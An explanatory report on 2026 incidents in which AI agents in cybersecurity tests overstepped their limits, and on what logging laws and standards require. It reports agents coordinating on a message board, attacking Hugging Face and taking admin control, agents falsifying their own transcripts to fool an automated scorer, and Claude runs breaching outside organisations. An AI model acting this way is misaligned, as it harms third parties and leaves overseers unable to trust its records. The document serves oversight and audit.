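OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. With the earlier transcripts, they had about 1,300. They took a new sample of 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, and found a likely author for six more. They estimate that the final set of transcripts covers a little over 90% of activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July.

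The larger set also changed their findings. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, showed a command or result that differed from what had happened. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments, part of an effort to fool the automated scorer. An earlier search for deception had missed all of them, and the later search missed at least one known case, so subtler changes could remain.

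OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems to conflict with the transcripts it gave the investigators, which contain altered results. The statement and the transcripts may concern different runs or logs. Until OpenAI explains the discrepancy, an auditor shouldn't treat these transcripts as accurate records of every command.

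There were other gaps.

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had learned the time, such as by running a clock command. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.
- When an agent's environment restarted, its transcript could lose recent activity. The investigators estimate that this removed 3–4% of what agents did after finding the message board.
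- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after agents had gained administrator access to the replacement package service and a day after they had taken control of the group of computers it ran on. The investigators found no successful edits to the messages, but couldn't rule them out.
- They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the package service.
- Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why.

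The transcripts were too long for people to read, often running to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large part of the data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators spot-checked the work but often had to trust it, and they can't rule out that the model misled them.

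### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the review period, from 26 June to 13 July. The review therefore didn't cover the message boards in May or the later attack on OpenAI's systems. It also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI's report discusses several of these subjects, but the investigators didn't see it before publication and couldn't confirm its claims.

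OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They stand by those conclusions, but say that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Readers can't check how much difference those decisions made.

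According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access. Such an investigation would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies address the cause. The six-day review answered narrower questions, and its findings improved greatly when OpenAI supplied more data. A report based only on the first set of transcripts would have missed the falsified results.

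### Violations that nobody had looked for

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic began reading transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude, its AI model, had gained access to other organisations' systems. It notified those organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

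According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The incidents involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports six affected runs.

State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that the earliest incidents took place in April and that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the breaches. Anthropic had run the tests without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. The company found evidence of the April incidents within a day or so of starting to look, though that evidence had existed for about three months or more.

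A third case also came to light only weeks after the event. An Australian Medicare portal was accessed on 18 June, but OpenAI learned of it only in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. Some record of the access must have survived until August, since its date could still be established then.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Others were told | Time from event to developer's knowledge |
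|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 9 days from the start |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three incidents | April | 24 July | The organisations on 27 July, the public on 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | The government on 10 September | 6 to 11 weeks |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least ten more days, and possibly as many as 40, to report its discovery to the government.

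### Were the logs missing, unread or unclear?

Anthropic's case is the clearest example of unread logs. Nobody was checking the existing records, so more detailed ones would not have led to earlier discovery. A simple automatic search for contact with outside addresses might have been enough, although it would have needed a list of permitted addresses to avoid flagging every legitimate connection.

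People at OpenAI read some of the evidence but had no clear rule for when to stop a test. An agent that probes a network during a hacking test may appear to be doing its job. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may pause or end a test. Under such a rule, the message board alone could have justified stopping the test on 27 June.

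The agents' technical permissions were also broader than their task required. They started the first message board without exploiting a flaw, using credentials that OpenAI had given them for fetching software. A check that tested only whether the credential was valid would have allowed those messages. Many tests shared the same credential, so its name in a log wasn't enough to identify the agent responsible.

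Both companies' records confirm the intrusion. Missing records mattered most when investigators later tried to establish the full extent of the attack. These gaps limit what anyone can say about how many agents took part, what else those agents did and whether they hid anything.

### What a count of incidents leaves out

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, figures that look very different from Anthropic's. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI has described incidents involving the institute and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

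| Review | Examined | With a finding | Share | What counted as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 141,006 runs | 6 | 0.004% | Involvement in a breach of an outside organisation |
| UK AI Security Institute | 122 runs | 10 | 8% | An unsanctioned action |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,200 agents on the message board | About 700 | 58% | Joining the attack on Hugging Face |

These percentages can't show whose agents behave worst, because the reviews used different measures and different ways of choosing runs. Even within one case, the percentage depends on which agents are included. The 700 agents that joined the attack were more than half of those on the message board, but at most a few percent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched in those tests.

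A count also depends on how well the search works. If a search detects each recorded violation with probability *s* and finds *n* of them, the expected total is about *n*/*s*. For Anthropic's six affected runs, that total would be about seven if *s* were 0.9 and 12 if it were 0.5. Nobody has published *s* for that review. In the METR investigation, the first attempt to trace the 15 messages found half as many as OpenAI's more thorough search, so a low value of *s* is quite possible.

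Reviewers could estimate *s* by planting artificial violations in the logs and counting how many the search finds. They could also have two teams search separately. If one team finds *n₁* violations, the other finds *n₂*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total is roughly

*n₁* × *n₂* / *m*.

When one team's list has six items, the other's has five and three items are on both, the estimated total is ten, of which the teams have found eight. This method works only if the teams search independently. If both look for the same known signs of intrusion, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

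Initial counts can also grow as an investigation continues. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that OpenAI later updated its description of the incident to include limited use of four accounts on outside services. The essay defends such corrections if they are dated, because readers can then see what the company knew at each stage.

Neither planted violations nor a second search team can reveal a violation that left no record in the logs. The victim's own records might show it, but two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case did not notice the intrusion until Anthropic told them.

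## What do laws and standards require to be recorded?

The EU AI Act contains the broadest legal duty to log what AI systems do, but that duty probably would not have covered most of the agents in OpenAI's July tests, even if it had already applied. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal OpenAI model.

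### The EU AI Act

The logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on a system's purpose. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system once it is on the market and in use.

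Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun to apply to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement. They will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market.

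The document agent probably isn't high-risk while it only summarises files and emails lawyers, but probably would be if the company used it to rank job applicants. Road vehicles and drones fall largely under their own laws, and Article 12 doesn't apply to them directly. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product safety laws make some of the Act's duties unnecessary. It may limit Articles 12 and 19 on this basis, but not Article 26.

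Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. An inspector could use the logs to check whether a police force had searched a database without permission.

For other systems, the Act lists the purposes a log must serve but not the fields it must contain, so a log could arguably comply without recording an email's recipient. Zhao objects that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.

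Authorities can request the logs, but the Act gives the company's client no general right to read them. The client needs a contract that grants access. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether an auditor they appoint can obtain it.

Two unfinished standards may add detail. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, reached the final-draft stage, an eight-week vote by national standards bodies, on 28 August 2026. A European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval on 29 September. Zhao hadn't been able to read either, so the objection about missing detail may not apply to them. Both will be voluntary, but if the Commission formally recognises the European one, providers that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

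### Recorders in automated cars

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane but may ask the driver to take over. Each car must have a recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving. It records when

- the automated system starts or stops driving;
- it asks the driver to take over, and why;
- an emergency manoeuvre begins or ends;
- the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as stopping because the driver hasn't responded;
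- the car detects a collision or a severe failure.

Each entry has a date and a time to the second. If the recorder logs a takeover request at 14:03:07, a collision at 14:03:12 and no handover in between, the automated system was still driving when the car crashed, even if the manufacturer or the driver later claims otherwise.

The regulation doesn't require the recorder to store the car's position, speed or surroundings. A separate event data recorder, the usual "black box", can supply the speed for a few seconds before a crash. The required entries can show who was in control. Without a position, though, they can't show whether the car was on a road where the automated system was allowed to drive, so they can't establish whether the system was within its authority.

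The regulation leaves storage periods and access to national law. Germany's Road Traffic Act also requires such cars to store their position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. People with a legal claim arising from the accident can get the data they need.

For cars without a driver, the same act requires much more, including position, software version, external commands, and network conditions such as delay and bandwidth. Records like these would have helped investigators in San Francisco determine how much poor connections contributed to the long stops. They wouldn't have shown how long a request waited before an agent opened it, which only the company's server could record.

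A UN working group has also drafted a regulation on automated driving that goes beyond lane keeping and covers data storage too. Adoption is planned for 2026.

In all these cases the car or its operator writes the main record. The regulation requires protection against tampering, but it does not require anyone else to keep a record. A roadside camera or another driver's dashcam may provide a second record by chance.

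### Drone Remote ID

Remote ID works like a number plate that a drone broadcasts by radio. Under Part 89 of the US federal aviation rules, most drones must send a message every second with an identifier, the time, and the drone's position, height and speed. The message must also include the position of the control station or, for drones that use an add-on broadcast module, the take-off point. EU rules require similar information, including the operator's registration number.

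The broadcast doesn't depend on the control link, so a receiver near the marked area can keep recording the survey drone's positions if the drone loses contact with its operator. An outsider would then have a copy of the messages from the three-minute outage that the company can't edit. But the US rules don't require anyone to keep such a copy, so it exists only if somebody within range recorded the broadcast.

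The allowed position error is also large. The US limit is 100 feet, about 30 metres, for 95% of readings. At 20 metres a second, with one message a second, the alibi test requires

*d₁* + *d₂* > 20 + 30 + 30 = 80 metres,

so the positions must average more than 40 metres inside the boundary. With 5 metres of error, 15 would be enough. Even this isn't a strict proof, because one reading in 20 may be further off than 30 metres.

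The larger problem is that nobody checks the position the drone reports, as Fu and colleagues pointed out. The received messages can therefore prove what the drone broadcast, but not where it was. They also don't contain the drone's permission, so an auditor still needs the grant and its map.

If the broadcast fails during a flight, US rules require the operator to land as soon as practicable. This is close to a fail-closed rule for logging, although an operator who has also lost the control link can't comply.

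### The AIMS draft for software agents

The most relevant proposal for the document agent is AIMS (AI Identity Management System), the draft standard that Zhao cites in the email case. In September 2026, the IETF working group on identities for software adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with AIMS. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, not that it has approved it. A "must" in the draft applies only to people who choose to implement it and creates no legal duty.

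The July text, *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), requires each audit log to contain at least

- the agent's verified identity;
- the user or system it acted for, if any;
- the resource or tool;
- the action requested and the decision on it;
- the time and a correlation identifier;
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision;
- any withdrawal or other remedy, and its cause.

According to Zhao, the September version still omits the action's arguments, so a record of the email to the press could read "doc-agent, for Alvarez, mail tool, send email, permitted". A record of an email to the law firm could be identical except for the time and the identifier. The list also lacks the outcome, so "permitted" doesn't show that the email went out.

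Yet the July text also requires records good enough to reconstruct an agent's behaviour, and the minimum list isn't enough for that. The draft already describes transaction tokens, which could help. A transaction token is a short-lived credential tied to the details of one transaction, such as the amount of a payment, and it becomes invalid if those details change. If the logs had to include these details and a hash of the token, an auditor could check the payment against its permission. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a voluntary security guide, already recommends that developers log arguments.

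AIMS is stricter about approvals. A confirmation in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorization, so the agent must link it to a grant from the authorization server. For example, the server could send a notification to the user's phone and issue the grant only after the user approves. An auditor then has a record that the agent didn't write. The July text says this method may need more design work for approvals in the middle of a task.

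NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, but neither of the two recent drafts that Zhao discusses would require a company to record the emails its agent sends. AI 300-1, published in July, offers templates for documenting datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. It therefore has no defined field for an approval gate, the component that decides whether an agent's proposed action takes effect. AI 200-2, published in August, covers evaluation.

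Zhao asks standard setters to add versioned controls, approvals tied to exact arguments, and a named second writer for every kind of consequential action. None of the rules below requires all three.

| Rule | Status on 7 October 2026 | How long records last | Who may read them | What they can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, but its logging duties don't apply yet | At least six months | Provider, deployer, authorities | Depends on the fields the provider chose |
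| UN Regulation 157 | Binding for approval of these cars where countries apply it | Set by national law | Set by national law | Whether the system or the driver was in control |
| Remote ID | Binding in the US and EU | No storage duty in the US rules | Anyone in range | Which drone broadcast which position |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Drafts, voluntary | Not yet public | Not yet public | Not yet clear |
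| AIMS | Working-group draft, voluntary | Set by each organisation | Set by each organisation | Whether a type of action had permission, but not its recipient or amount |
| NIST AI 300-1 and AI 200-2 | Public drafts, voluntary | Not logging rules | Not logging rules | What a developer documented or tested |

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

More detailed records are easier to audit, but they can also expose confidential information and help attackers. A log containing the text of every email would reveal the law firm's advice to anyone who could open it, and a long record of drone flights would reveal which customers the company visits. Kasselman warns that someone who finds a complete access token in a log could use it to act as the agent, and recommends logging only an identifier or a hash.

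The AI Act doesn't override data protection law. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the Act's six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules. A company that wants to keep personal data longer needs a separate justification.

Keeping logs for only 30 days would have destroyed useful evidence in 2026, because Anthropic's earliest incidents came to light after 12 to 16 weeks and the Medicare access after 6 to 11. Six months would have been long enough for both, but not for a client who complains after a year. The German rule for cars is a sensible compromise, because ordinary data is deleted early and accident data is kept longer, but it works only if somebody notices the incident before the ordinary data is deleted.

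Another option is to delete the content early and keep hashes. A plain hash of an email address gives little privacy, because anyone with a list of 10,000 likely addresses can hash them all in a fraction of a second and look for a match. The gateway can prevent this by adding a long random value *s* and storing

*H*(*s*, address).

The company keeps *s* separately and gives it to the auditor only for a disputed email. When the retention period ends, the company deletes *s* and the address. The hash then no longer identifies anybody in practice, but the log's hash chain still passes its checks.

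Hashes work for checking exact matches, such as whether the agent sent the approved attachment. They can't show whether an email's text revealed a client's name, because checking that requires reading the text. The company could keep the text for six months and the hashes, grants and decisions for three years, and suspend deletion as soon as anyone disputes an email.

Cost is a weaker objection to recording the fields that matter most. If a signed position fix takes 100 bytes, a 40-minute survey flight with one fix a second produces 240 kB. Camera images and other data at 100 kB a second would add 240 MB. Over 900 flights, the fixes would take up 216 MB and the other data 216 GB. Staff time probably costs more than storage, since somebody has to maintain the second writer, compare the logs and investigate the differences.

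Trade secrets are a reason to restrict who reads the records, but not a reason to avoid making them. An independent auditor can examine the logs under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the claim, the decision rule, the verdict and a list of any missing records. The auditor should choose which logs to examine, so that the company can't withhold the logs from a bad month.
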